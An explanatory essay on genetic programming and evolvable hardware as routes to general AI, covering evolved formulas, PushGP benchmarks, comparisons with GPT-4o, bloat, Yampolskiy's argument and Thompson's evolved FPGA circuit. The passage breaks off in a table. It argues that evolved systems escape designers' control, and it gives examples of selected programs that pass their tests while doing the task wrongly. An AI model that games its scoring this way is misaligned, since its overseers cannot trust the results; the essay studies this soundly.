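# Genetic programming and evolvable hardware as routes to artificial general intelligence, and how they differ from hand-written software

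## What it means to evolve a program instead of writing one

Genetic programming produces computer programs by breeding them. A computer generates a population of candidate programs, runs and scores each one, and builds the next population from altered copies of the better scorers. Evolvable hardware applies the same procedure to electronic circuits, which engineers score in simulation or on real chips. Both are forms of evolutionary computation, an idea nearly as old as the stored-program computer. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 of a "genetical or evolutionary search". Two years later Turing likened a machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Lawrence Fogel evolved simple state machines in the 1960s, and the modern field dates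 from a 1992 book by John Koza.

A programmer ordinarily decides what a program should do, works out a procedure that does it, and writes the procedure down. In the resulting hand-written software, each part is there for a reason the programmer could state. In genetic programming, the designer supplies a test for any candidate program and the raw materials for building candidates, instead of writing the procedure. A search then looks for code that passes the test. Arthur Samuel, an early AI researcher, put the aim in 1959 as "Tell the computer what to do, not how to do it".

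Spector, in *Intelligence Evolving*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand, in which the target is the curve y = x³ − 0.2. A programmer who knew the formula would just type it in. The search is given only ten points on the curve, at x = 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, and can build formulas from four arithmetic operations, the variable x and the constant 0.1. A candidate's score is the sum of its errors at the ten points, so lower is better. The best formulas at four stages of the run simplify as follows.

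| Generation | Best formula, simplified | Total error at the ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1x² / (1 − x²) − 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | x³ − 0.1x − 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 12 | x² − 0.2x − 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 22 | x³ − 0.2 | 0 |

The run ends with the correct formula, which builds 0.2 by subtracting 0.1 twice. Before simplification, the generation-12 formula has many nested brackets and includes a step no author would have written, which multiplies by 0.1 − 0.1 and then divides by the result. The formula works only because genetic programming systems conventionally let division by zero return 1. It simplifies to a quadratic, although the generation-5 formula had included the cubed term. The quadratic displaced that earlier formula because it fit the ten test points better. At x = 10, well outside the test range, the true value is 999.8, the generation-5 formula gives 998.9, and the quadratic gives 97.81.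 The score measured error only at the ten points, so nothing in the run favoured a formula that was accurate elsewhere.

### The evolutionary loop

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, so parents that do well tend to have offspring that do well. Philosophers have since found exceptions, such as populations that satisfy all three principles yet stay at equilibrium, but the principles remain the usual starting point. None of them requires DNA, so a computer can satisfy them too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes replication as copying a data structure in memory, variation as random changes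 to the copy, and selection as whatever rule the researcher programs.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a solution by scoring a population of candidates, picking parents, producing offspring, and deciding which candidates stay, then repeating these steps until it reaches a stopping point. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, list what the designer must choose: a representation, which is a data structure able to express possible solutions; a fitness function, which computes the score used to choose which candidates reproduce; and rules for selection and variation. Variation operators make new candidates from old ones. Mutation changes one parent at random, while recombination, or crossover, mixes material from two or more parents. For programs, crossover typically swaps branches of their tree structures.

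Evolutionary search beats random guessing only if similar candidates tend to have similar scores, because searching near a good candidate is then more likely to turn up another good one than searching the whole space. Otherwise, inheritance carries no useful information. Even in favourable cases, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution or to recognise it. Eiben and Smith repeat a saying in the field that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem", meaning that an expert can often build a better solver by tailoring it to the peculiarities of one problem, though doing so might take years.

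Biologists now usually use "genotype" to mean an organism's hereditary constituents and "phenotype" to mean its characteristics. The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen coined both words in 1909, in work on beans. According to *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026), his phenotype was a statistical notion, the average around which a measured trait varied. In evolutionary computation, the genotype is the encoded description that the algorithm copies and varies, and the phenotype is the program, circuit or behaviour it produces. In Koza's style of genetic programming the two are nearly the same, since the algorithm varies the same tree that the computer executes. Other systems vary a list of integers and then translate it into a program. Robots add another step, because a controller's score depends on how the robot behaves in its surroundings. Eiben and Smith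 describe the connection between design details and that behaviour as weak and noisy.

Selection acts on a program's behavior (its phenotype), while its offspring inherit its code (its genotype). Many different programs compute the same function, and they all get the same score if scoring depends only on outputs, however tangled their code is.

### Artificial and natural selection

Horse breeders choose which horses to mate, with speed or size in mind. A fitness function automates this choice. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a legged robot to walk with a stable gait. The researcher scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and breeds from the controllers that went farthest. This is artificial selection, since a person has set the criterion. Other digital experiments have no fitness function. Programs that copy themselves compete for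 processor time or storage space, and those that get copied persist. Researchers use this form of natural selection mostly to study open-ended evolution, which has no fixed target.

Evolving a program differs from writing one by degree. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that an evolutionary process becomes less typically Darwinian the more that agents with foresight direct it. They propose domestication as the better model for how companies develop AI systems, since people can select for traits such as docility, but acknowledge that the comparison would no longer hold if AI systems came to reproduce without human supervision.

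Genetic programming resembles breeding, except that no person judges each candidate. A horse breeder looks at each animal and can reject a fast one that bites, and in Turing's sketch the experimenter also did the judging. In genetic programming, the designer writes the criteria beforehand as a fitness function, which a machine applies to thousands of candidates, most of which nobody will ever look at. Anything the designer forgot to include has no effect on the selection.

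### Genetic programming's relatives

Genetic algorithms, in the narrow sense, evolve fixed-length strings, traditionally of ones and zeros. The designer decides in advance what each position means, such as whether a component is present or how large it is, and the search fills in the values. Genetic programming leaves more of the structure open because programs can vary in length and nest inside one another. Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers. The original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Neuroevolution evolves artificial neural networks by varying their connection strengths, their layout, or both.

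Like genetic programming, program synthesis by logical deduction aims to let people state what a program should do and leave the code to a machine, but the two methods have little else in common. A deductive system derives a program that provably meets a formal specification, which must state completely what the designer wants. Genetic programming needs only a way to tell better programs from worse ones. McDermott and O'Reilly draw a similar contrast with inductive programming, which typically handles only programs known to be correct, whereas a genetic programming population consists mostly of programs that run without error but do the job badly.

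### Training by gradient

Nobody writes the inside of a neural network either. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model has billions of them. Training starts from one network and a loss function that measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient, the slope of the loss. The training program changes all the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process many times.

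Gradient training, like evolution, uses a score to select the result. The designer chooses the score, the data and the general form of the network, the procedure sets the parameters, and nobody could give a reason for the value of any particular one. Evolution tries changes and then tests which ones helped, whereas gradient training computes the direction of improvement before changing anything. Gradient training also adjusts a single model instead of keeping a population, and it needs a differentiable system, in which small changes to the parameters produce small, calculable changes in the loss. Swapping a plus sign for a multiplication sign in a program is a discrete change, so it has no gradient to follow. Sometimes the score itself is the obstacle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model so that its answers match what it reports about its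 own knowledge. The score compares replies to two separate questions, which standard backpropagation treats as independent inputs, so the paper uses evolution strategies, which only require running the model and scoring it.

Those strategies have lately blurred the border. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to whole language models of up to eight billion parameters. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of copy i, and scores every copy on the task. It then rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving each copy a weight Zᵢ, and updates the parent's parameters θ by

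θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the step size. Noise that helped pulls the parent towards it and noise that hurt pushes the parent away. With only 30 copies per round, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 66.8% on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, against 55.1% for the best of the reinforcement-learning methods that Qiu and colleagues tried.

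*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that for most of a training run, all 30 copies can score worse than their parent while the parent steadily improves. Random changes of that size nearly always do damage, but some do less than others, so the weighted average of the changes still points toward higher scores. Following only the best of the 30, scaled down to a normal step, also made progress, but clearly less. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, with d parameters and N copies, the average step has a component of size α along the true slope and a sideways component of about α√((d − 1)/N). Averaging over 30 copies preserves the component along the slope and reduces the sideways one by a factor of about five and a half. The process is closer to a very noisy estimate of the gradient than to survival of the fittest.

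Backpropagation is still the usual way to train language models, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining one with evolution, rather than adjusting a trained one, takes large populations. Still, the overlap between the two methods affects which findings about one apply to the other. A problem that arises from selecting systems by score should appear under both methods, while one that arises from blind variation or from competition within a population may appear only under evolution.

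### General intelligence and the two claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks people can. An evolved formula for a single curve falls far short of this, as does a program that excels at one game. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several other definitions, including Mark Gubrud's from 1997, which required systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, and OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

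*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition closest to the one used here. It requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten equally weighted abilities adapted from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which is why the word "learn" belongs in the definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That may be a fair criticism of the word "general", but the human range is still the relevant standard for an argument from evolution, because it is the one evolution is known to have reached.

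The first claim to be tested is that an evolutionary process run by people could produce AGI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, set out the reasoning, which they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past.
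4. So before long, genetic algorithms will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and the next two open to serious doubt. The argument also doesn't show whether evolution would be the easiest route to AGI, or one that anybody would choose.

The second claim is that people who obtained a general intelligence this way would have limited control over it, and less than if they had written it. It also rests on premises that can be checked separately:

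1. A fitness function scores what a candidate does in the situations that the designer tests.
2. Many different programs behave alike in those situations and differently in others, as the quadratic and the cubic did at x = 10.
3. No author chose the parts of the winning program, so nobody holds a list of reasons from which to predict what it will do elsewhere.
4. So a designer who selects a system for its behaviour has less control over its goals and conduct than one who writes it.

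Evolving a program differs from writing one in degree. Hand-written software also goes wrong, often in ways its programmers never foresaw, and a designer who evolves programs still chooses how to score them, what components to build them from and when to stop.

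## Genetic programming: how programs are bred

In the form John Koza made standard, genetic programming represents each program as a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, and each branching point is an operation on whatever its branches return. The expression x + 3y has a plus sign at the top, with x on one branch and the product of 3 and y on the other. Trees are convenient for breeding because a computer can replace any branch with another and still have a program that runs.

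### Setting up a run

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, lists five decisions the designer makes before a run: the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, parameters such as population size, and the rule for stopping. Terminals are the leaves of the program tree, usually the program's inputs and some constants. Functions sit at the branching points. The four arithmetic operations may be enough to fit a curve, while the functions for a robot that mops floors might include moving, turning and swishing the mop.

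Branches can be grafted freely only if every function accepts any value that a branch can return, a property Koza called closure. For this reason, systems usually let division by zero return 1, and a robot's "move forward" may do nothing when the robot faces a wall. The available functions and values must also be able to express a solution. For example, arithmetic on x and a few whole numbers can approximate eˣ but never equal it.

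The run starts with random trees. In the "full" method, the computer picks only functions until the tree reaches a set depth and then only terminals, so all the leaves are equally deep. In the "grow" method, it may pick a terminal sooner, which produces lopsided trees. Koza's usual procedure creates half the population with each method, using maximum depths that typically range from two to six.

### A worked example

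Suppose the target is the curve y = x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1. The terminals are x and random constants, and the functions are the four arithmetic operations. A program's score is the sum of its absolute errors at 21 points (−1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0), and the run stops when some program scores below 0.1. This example uses four programs, which are enough to show the steps, but real populations contain thousands, sometimes millions.

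| Random program | What it computes | Total error at the 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x · x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x · (−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

The first program differs from the target by x² at each point, and these errors add up to 7.7. The second differs by x, and its absolute errors add up to 11. The fitness function therefore ranks the first program, a straight line, above the second, a parabola, even though the target is also a parabola.

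Most systems choose parents by tournament. The computer draws a few programs at random, and the one with the best score becomes a parent. If it drew two at a time, with repeats allowed, the four programs here would win with probabilities 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Only the order of the scores matters, so one outstanding program cannot fill the next generation with its offspring, and a poor one still has some chance of reproducing.

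The simplest way to fill a place in the next generation is to copy a parent unchanged. Here the run might copy x + 1. Subtree mutation swaps a random branch for a newly generated one. If it replaces the constant 2 in the third program with x ÷ x, the program returns 1 everywhere, and its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. Subtree crossover picks a point in each of two parents and replaces the branch at one point with a copy of the branch at the other. Many crossovers are useless. For example, one between the first and fourth programs could easily produce another program that just returns x.

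Crossing the two best programs can produce an exact solution. If the branch x + 1 from the first replaces one x in the second, the result is 1 + (x + 1) · x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1 and has an error of 0. Putting the whole of x² + 1 in place of the constant in x + 1 would also work. Each of these two trees has five points, so there are 25 ways to graft a branch of the first onto the second, and six of them give exactly the right answer, though the odds are worse for larger programs.

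Most points in a tree are leaves, so if crossover chose every point with equal probability, it would mostly swap single inputs and constants. Koza's systems therefore chose a function nine times in ten. They also produced about 90% of offspring by crossover and made little use of mutation, which McDermott and O'Reilly attribute to Koza's wish to show that the method differed from random search. A run traditionally lasts between ten and fifty generations unless a program meets the target sooner, and the designer keeps the best program found.

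### Other representations and other ways to select

Later systems changed nearly every part of this method. Linear genetic programming replaces the tree with a list of instructions that read and write numbered registers, much as machine code does. Cartesian genetic programming encodes a network of operations as a list of integers. Three integers define each node, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its operation. Several later nodes can use the same result, which a plain tree would have to recompute each time. Grammar-guided systems build programs using a formal grammar that the user supplies, so every candidate is legal code in the chosen language.

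Programs that mix numbers, text and lists are awkward to breed, because most random grafts put the wrong type of data somewhere. PushGP, a stack-based system, avoids this problem by using a language designed for the purpose, called Push. Each type of data has its own stack, and instructions take their arguments from these stacks and put their results back on them. If an argument is missing, the instruction does nothing, so almost any sequence of instructions runs. The program also sits on a stack, so an instruction can repeat or skip parts of it.

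Koza's automatically defined functions let evolved programs reuse code, much as human programmers write a routine once and call it from many places. Each candidate program has a main branch and one or more branches that define functions for the main branch to call, and all the branches evolve together. Other operators can add, copy or delete functions during the run, so the designer does not have to guess how many the solution needs.

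Lexicase selection chooses parents by their results on individual test cases rather than by their total error. For each parent, it puts the test cases in a random order, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the ones among these that do best on the second, and continues until one program remains. A program that is poor on average but unusually good at an awkward case can therefore become a parent, whereas a total error would hide that strength.

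### Early attempts at machine intelligence

In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM described a "learning machine" that altered short programs for a simulated computer until they could handle simple problems about individual bits. It kept a record for each instruction, credited or blamed the instruction according to whether the whole program had succeeded, and replaced instructions with poor records. It had no population of programs. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but Marvin Minsky, reviewing the work in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), judged that it had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Whether an instruction helps depends on the instructions around it, so the success or failure of the whole program was a poor guide to which instructions to keep.

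John McCarthy discussed Friedberg's approach in 1963 and, according to McDermott and O'Reilly, already raised the main difficulties, including how rare good programs are among all possible ones, how the operators that alter programs behave, and how a program might develop a modular structure. McDermott and O'Reilly consider many of these questions still open.

Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh did better with a simpler kind of program. In *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966), they treated prediction as the core of intelligence and evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A finite-state machine is always in one of a few internal states. Each time it receives a symbol, it outputs a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one. Mutation added or deleted a state, or changed an output or a transition.

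In one experiment the sequence recorded whether each successive whole number was prime, and the score included a small penalty for extra states. Evolution produced a single-state machine that always predicted "not prime". It scored well without doing any arithmetic, because primes become rarer as numbers grow and "not prime" is correct for 82% of the numbers up to 700. McDermott and O'Reilly regard Fogel's work as probably the first successful genetic programming. Tree-shaped programs followed in 1985, when Nichael Cramer evolved one that multiplied.

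### Koza's human-competitive results

By the 1990s the obvious complaint was that the field solved only toy problems. Koza responded with a standard that did not depend on the opinion of other researchers in evolutionary computation. A result is "human-competitive" if it meets any of eight criteria set out by Koza and Poli. For example, a result qualifies if it could be patented, if it deserves publication as a scientific result regardless of how it was produced, if it improves on the best human solution to a long-standing problem, or if it wins a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

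Koza and Poli list 36 such results from genetic programming. They include several algorithms for quantum computers, one of which, for the depth-two AND/OR query problem, was better than any previously published. The "Humies", an annual award for human-competitive results from evolutionary methods, began in 2004.

Genetic programming suited quantum computing well because few people had an intuition for what a good quantum program looks like, but a simulator could score any candidate automatically. It has also done well at finding formulas that fit data when nobody knows what form they should take. In such fields an approximate answer is often good enough, and a small improvement may be worth money.

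Koza linked the growing list of successes to faster computers and longer runs. One run on a 1,000-node machine took 28.8 days, compared with an average of 3.4 days for the group's typical run, and produced two patentable inventions. But none of the eight criteria concerns a program's length or the range of tasks it can handle. A very small design can be patented, so even a long list of human-competitive results is weak evidence that evolution can produce the kind of software programmers write.

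### Ordinary programming exercises

For that, the field needed tests closer to everyday programming. The first widely used set, PSB1, appeared in 2015 with 29 textbook exercises. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports that PushGP initially solved 22 of them and succeeded in an average of 23 runs out of 100. Improved versions solved 25 and succeeded in an average of 42 runs. A problem counts as solved if at least one run produces a program that passes every training case and every case in a separate, unseen set.

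Helmuth and Kelly then assembled PSB2, a harder set of 25 problems from coding websites and college courses. In one of them, Fuel Cost, the program must divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. PushGP solved it in 50 runs out of 100. It solved 13 of the 25 problems at least once, eight of them in fewer than 10 of the 100 runs, and averaged about 10 successes per 100 runs across all 25. It never solved Spin Words, in which the program must reverse every word of five or more letters. After automatic simplification, the shortest solutions ranged from 9 to 33 instructions.

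The average is low partly because Helmuth and Kelly excluded any problem that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs. But the system also received a good deal of help. For Fizz Buzz, where the program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, the ingredients included all three words and the numbers 3 and 5. PushGP still had to find the right combination among 118 ingredients, which it did in a quarter of its runs.

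As with Spector's ten points, a program could pass every training case and still be wrong, even when there were 200 cases. On the greatest-common-divisor problem, a third of the programs that passed all 200 training cases failed on the 2,000 unseen ones. Two programs passed the training cases for Bouncing Balls, a problem about the distance a ball travels, and both failed on new data. Helmuth and Kelly note that this was particularly common on the yes-or-no problems in PSB1, because with two possible answers a program can easily be right for the wrong reasons.

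### Comparisons with language models

*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) compared published genetic programming results with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model. The two performed about equally well on the benchmark problems. Copilot was much more practical, because genetic programming was slow, needed many test cases with correct answers, and often produced bloated code that was hard to read.

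In such comparisons, Copilot is given a description of the task, which may almost state the procedure, while genetic programming is given only examples of inputs and outputs. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with examples alone, with a description alone, and with both. For each PSB2 task, they ran PushGP 100 times and queried GPT-4o 100 times with each type of prompt.

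| Method | Information supplied | Tasks solved with 200 examples | Tasks solved with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | Examples | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | Examples | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | Description (no examples) | 13 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | Description and examples | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The methods differed more than the counts suggest. On the greatest-common-divisor task, GPT-4o succeeded in all 100 attempts when given the description, while PushGP succeeded in 14. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not solve with any prompt, but it solved most of those in only a few runs. Together they solved 23 of the 25 tasks.

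PushGP, one of the strongest systems for evolving general-purpose programs, improved from 13 tasks to 17 largely because of a change to lexicase selection. It scored programs on a random quarter of the training cases in each generation, so it could run for 1,200 generations instead of 300 with the same amount of computation. It also dropped crossover, the operator central to Koza's approach, and produced every offspring with a mutation operator that adds and deletes instructions.

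Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one attempt per query, with no chance to run its code and correct it. In *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025), Codex, an older OpenAI model, worked in a loop that tested and repaired its programs, and it solved 20 of the problems at least once in Python and 18 in C++. Hernandez and colleagues also cite a count of 20 problems solved by Copilot, from *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its near-tie with PushGP doesn't show how genetic programming compares with current models.

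Some of the language models' success may also come from familiarity with the problems. Earlier work by Hernandez's group found that GPT-4o did best on problems that often appear online. PushGP had no such advantage because it built its programs from random instructions. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that the computing budgets were unequal, since training a language model takes vastly more computation than a PushGP run.

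### Why evolved programs stay small

Evolutionary search needs similar candidates to have similar scores, but similar programs often don't. Reversing one comparison can ruin a sorting routine, and half of a useful loop may score no better than no loop at all. Crossover can also fail because code that worked in one program may refer to values that mean something else in another. John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, who made this argument in 2009, found no evolved program in the literature with more than two nested loops.

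As a run continues, programs tend to grow while their scores hardly improve, which is known as bloat. One reason is that crossover produces many very short programs, most of them too small to be useful. Selection removes these, which raises the average length. Useless code can also protect a program, because a crossover cut that lands in it does no damage.

The arithmetic of selection shows how little it takes. Let ℓ be a program's length and f its fitness, with higher values better. Suppose programs reproduce in proportion to fitness and variation leaves length unchanged on average. Then the expected change in average length over one generation is

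Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness and the covariance Cov(ℓ, f) is positive if longer programs tend to be fitter. Even a slight tendency makes the population grow. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty, cℓ, from each program's fitness. The covariance of length with the new score is Cov(ℓ, f) − c · Var(ℓ), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of length, so resetting c to Cov(ℓ, f)/Var(ℓ) in each generation keeps the average length about constant. A fixed penalty is harder to get right. If c is too small the programs keep growing, and if it is too large the population fills with tiny programs that do nothing.

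Breeding a program takes a lot of computing time because the computer has to run every candidate. The time needed is roughly proportional to the product of the number of generations, the population size, the average program length and the number of test cases. Helmuth and Kelly allowed 60 million program executions per run, which covered 1,000 programs tested on 200 cases in each of 300 generations. On the Fuel Cost problem, a generation took about five minutes on average, so a run that used all 300 generations would take about a day, while a competent programmer could write the same program in a few minutes.

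William Langdon has studied runs that continue far beyond the usual fifty generations. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), he and Wolfgang Banzhaf evolved formulas for up to a million generations to fit a sixth-degree curve, and crossover created programs of more than two billion instructions. The populations kept improving, but the depth of the trees limited their progress.

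Langdon's explanation is that deep programs lose information on the way to their output. Multiplying by zero erases whatever the other branch computed, "true OR anything" is true, and rounding removes small differences. If each level passed on a disturbance nine times in ten, only about one disturbance in 200 would survive fifty levels. A mutation deep in such a tree usually leaves the output unchanged, so selection cannot favor good changes over bad ones. This makes large programs robust but also hard to improve. Langdon and Banzhaf suggest that evolution would do better with more open structures than with ever deeper nesting.

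Jürgen Schmidhuber's criticism is that the variation operator does not learn from the run. Standard crossover still cuts programs at random in the last generation, when the run may have tested millions of them, whereas people who write programs learn which edits are likely to help. In 1987 Schmidhuber proposed evolving the methods of modification along with the programs, so that the system could learn how to learn. However, judging one such method requires testing many of the programs it produces, which multiplies an already large amount of computation. Language models offer another way to get an informed operator, since they have learned from code that people wrote.

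These obstacles compound one another. Bloat makes each test take more computation and pushes more code to depths where changes have no effect, and a blind operator makes many of its changes there. Faster computers help only with the added computation.

### Yampolskiy's question

In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked why nobody evolves software. The question grew out of an April Fools' joke, a post announcing that Google would lay off programmers and let evolution develop its software, which led some journalists to request interviews. Yampolskiy's argument runs roughly as follows:

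1. If simulated evolution worked on programs as natural selection worked on organisms, researchers would have evolved complex software by now and would keep their runs going for as long as new things appeared.
2. Nobody has evolved nontrivial software from scratch and without human help.
3. The likeliest reason is that the search needs far more computation than anyone has or will soon have.
4. So evolution will not replace programmers, and it is also unlikely to produce dangerously capable AI.

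"Nontrivial" here means that an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write the program. "From scratch" allows existing software libraries but no earlier version of the program. This excludes genetic improvement, in which evolution modifies working code that people wrote, as when GenProg evolves bug fixes. Yampolskiy reviewed surveys and prize-winning results and concluded that the human-competitive ones were all optimisations of some kind. A system called AI Programmer needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans".

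The second premise described the field fairly, and the later PSB2 results do little to change that. The PSB2 problems are short exercises, and PushGP's smallest solutions have a few dozen instructions at most. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* also observes that evolutionary algorithms, despite their successes, tend to produce solutions of limited complexity.

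Yampolskiy goes further and likens the field's progress to what random search would achieve with more computing power, which seems too harsh. The shortest solution to Fuel Cost has 9 instructions, and PushGP had 117 ingredients to choose from, which makes about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length. Half the runs succeeded, though each tested at most 300,000 programs. The comparison is crude because many different programs solve the task and the system favoured some ingredients over others, but a gap of some thirteen orders of magnitude is hard to attribute to luck. Selection does guide the search on small programs, but its failure on larger ones still needs explaining.

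Yampolskiy reaches the third premise by eliminating alternatives. Thousands of researchers are unlikely to have all programmed the algorithm wrongly. Fitness functions for complex software are hard to write, but so are the specifications that human programmers work from. Programs that never halt are not a great obstacle, because the system can impose a time limit. The remaining explanation is a lack of computing power. Yampolskiy notes that if all the DNA on Earth were active at once, cells would read about 10³⁹ bases per second, about 10²² times the number of operations that Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer of the 2010s, could perform per second.

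That figure measures the activity of all living things, most of which had nothing to do with finding anything like a computer program, so it is not an estimate of how much computing it would take to evolve an hour's worth of software. Yampolskiy's conclusion also offers a different explanation, that working programs are scattered through a huge, discrete space in which small steps do not lead from one to the next. Time and money will solve the problem if only computing power is missing. But if the steps are the problem, a larger computer will mostly produce more failures, and the remedy is a better representation or a better variation operator. The evidence on bloat and on deep trees favours the second explanation, at least for the classical methods.

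The reassurance about dangerous AI is the weakest part, because failure to evolve source code from random instructions is little evidence about whether other things can be evolved. Yampolskiy concedes that evolving neural networks remains "a strong possibility" for producing AGI. Yampolskiy also challenged the field to evolve a nontrivial program from scratch and without human help. Systems that use a language model to propose the changes do not meet those terms, since the model has learned from an enormous amount of human code.

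## Evolvable hardware: circuits found by selection

Evolved programs stay small largely because one changed instruction often ruins a program. Mutations to electronic circuits can have more gradual effects, such as slightly raising a voltage or lengthening a delay, and a score that measures those quantities can reward a small improvement. Vasicek (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, gives this smoothness as a possible reason why evolution has done better with analogue circuits, whose signals vary continuously, than with digital ones. Evolution can also use physical properties of real circuits that engineers normally try to suppress, such as stray capacitance and sensitivity to heat.

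### Reconfigurable chips

Most experiments on real circuits have used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can rewire. It contains identical cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation such as AND or OR. Bits in the chip's memory set switches that determine what each cell does and where its inputs come from. Loading new bits makes a different physical circuit in the same silicon, whereas loading a new program into a processor leaves the processor's circuits unchanged.

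The full set of bits, called the bitstream, can serve as a genotype, and the resulting circuit is the phenotype. A genetic algorithm flips bits or recombines two bitstreams. Flipping one bit might turn an AND into an OR, or connect a cell to its left-hand neighbour instead of the one above.

Intrinsic evolution loads each candidate circuit onto a real chip and measures its behavior, while extrinsic evolution scores the candidate in a simulation. A simulated circuit can use only the effects the simulator includes, so a good design should work on any device the simulator describes accurately. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, point out that simulators usually leave out small manufacturing differences, such as variation in the thickness of copper tracks. A real chip has all of these differences, including unmeasured ones.

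### Thompson's tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex became the first to evolve an FPGA's configuration directly on the chip. The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would find this easy with a clock to time the input, or with a resistor and capacitor to filter it, but Thompson provided neither. The chip's cells respond in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought the task was impossible.

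The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass a signal straight across. Configuring each cell took 18 bits, so the corner took 1,800 bits and had about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

The run began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each generation kept the best string unchanged and replaced the other 49 with offspring. Parents were chosen by rank, with the best string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

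To score a circuit, a desktop computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound in random order, five of each tone. An integrator, a simple analogue circuit, added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, Σ₁ is the sum over the five 1 kHz bursts and Σ₁₀ the sum over the five 10 kHz bursts, then

fitness ∝ | k₁ · Σ₁ iₜ − k₂ · Σ₁₀ iₜ |

The absolute value means that either tone can produce the high output. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than one percent. Thompson set them by measurement so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. With both constants equal to 1, tiny quirks in the measurement gave such circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, also failed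 because it gave no credit for small improvements.

The best circuit passed through the following stages.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
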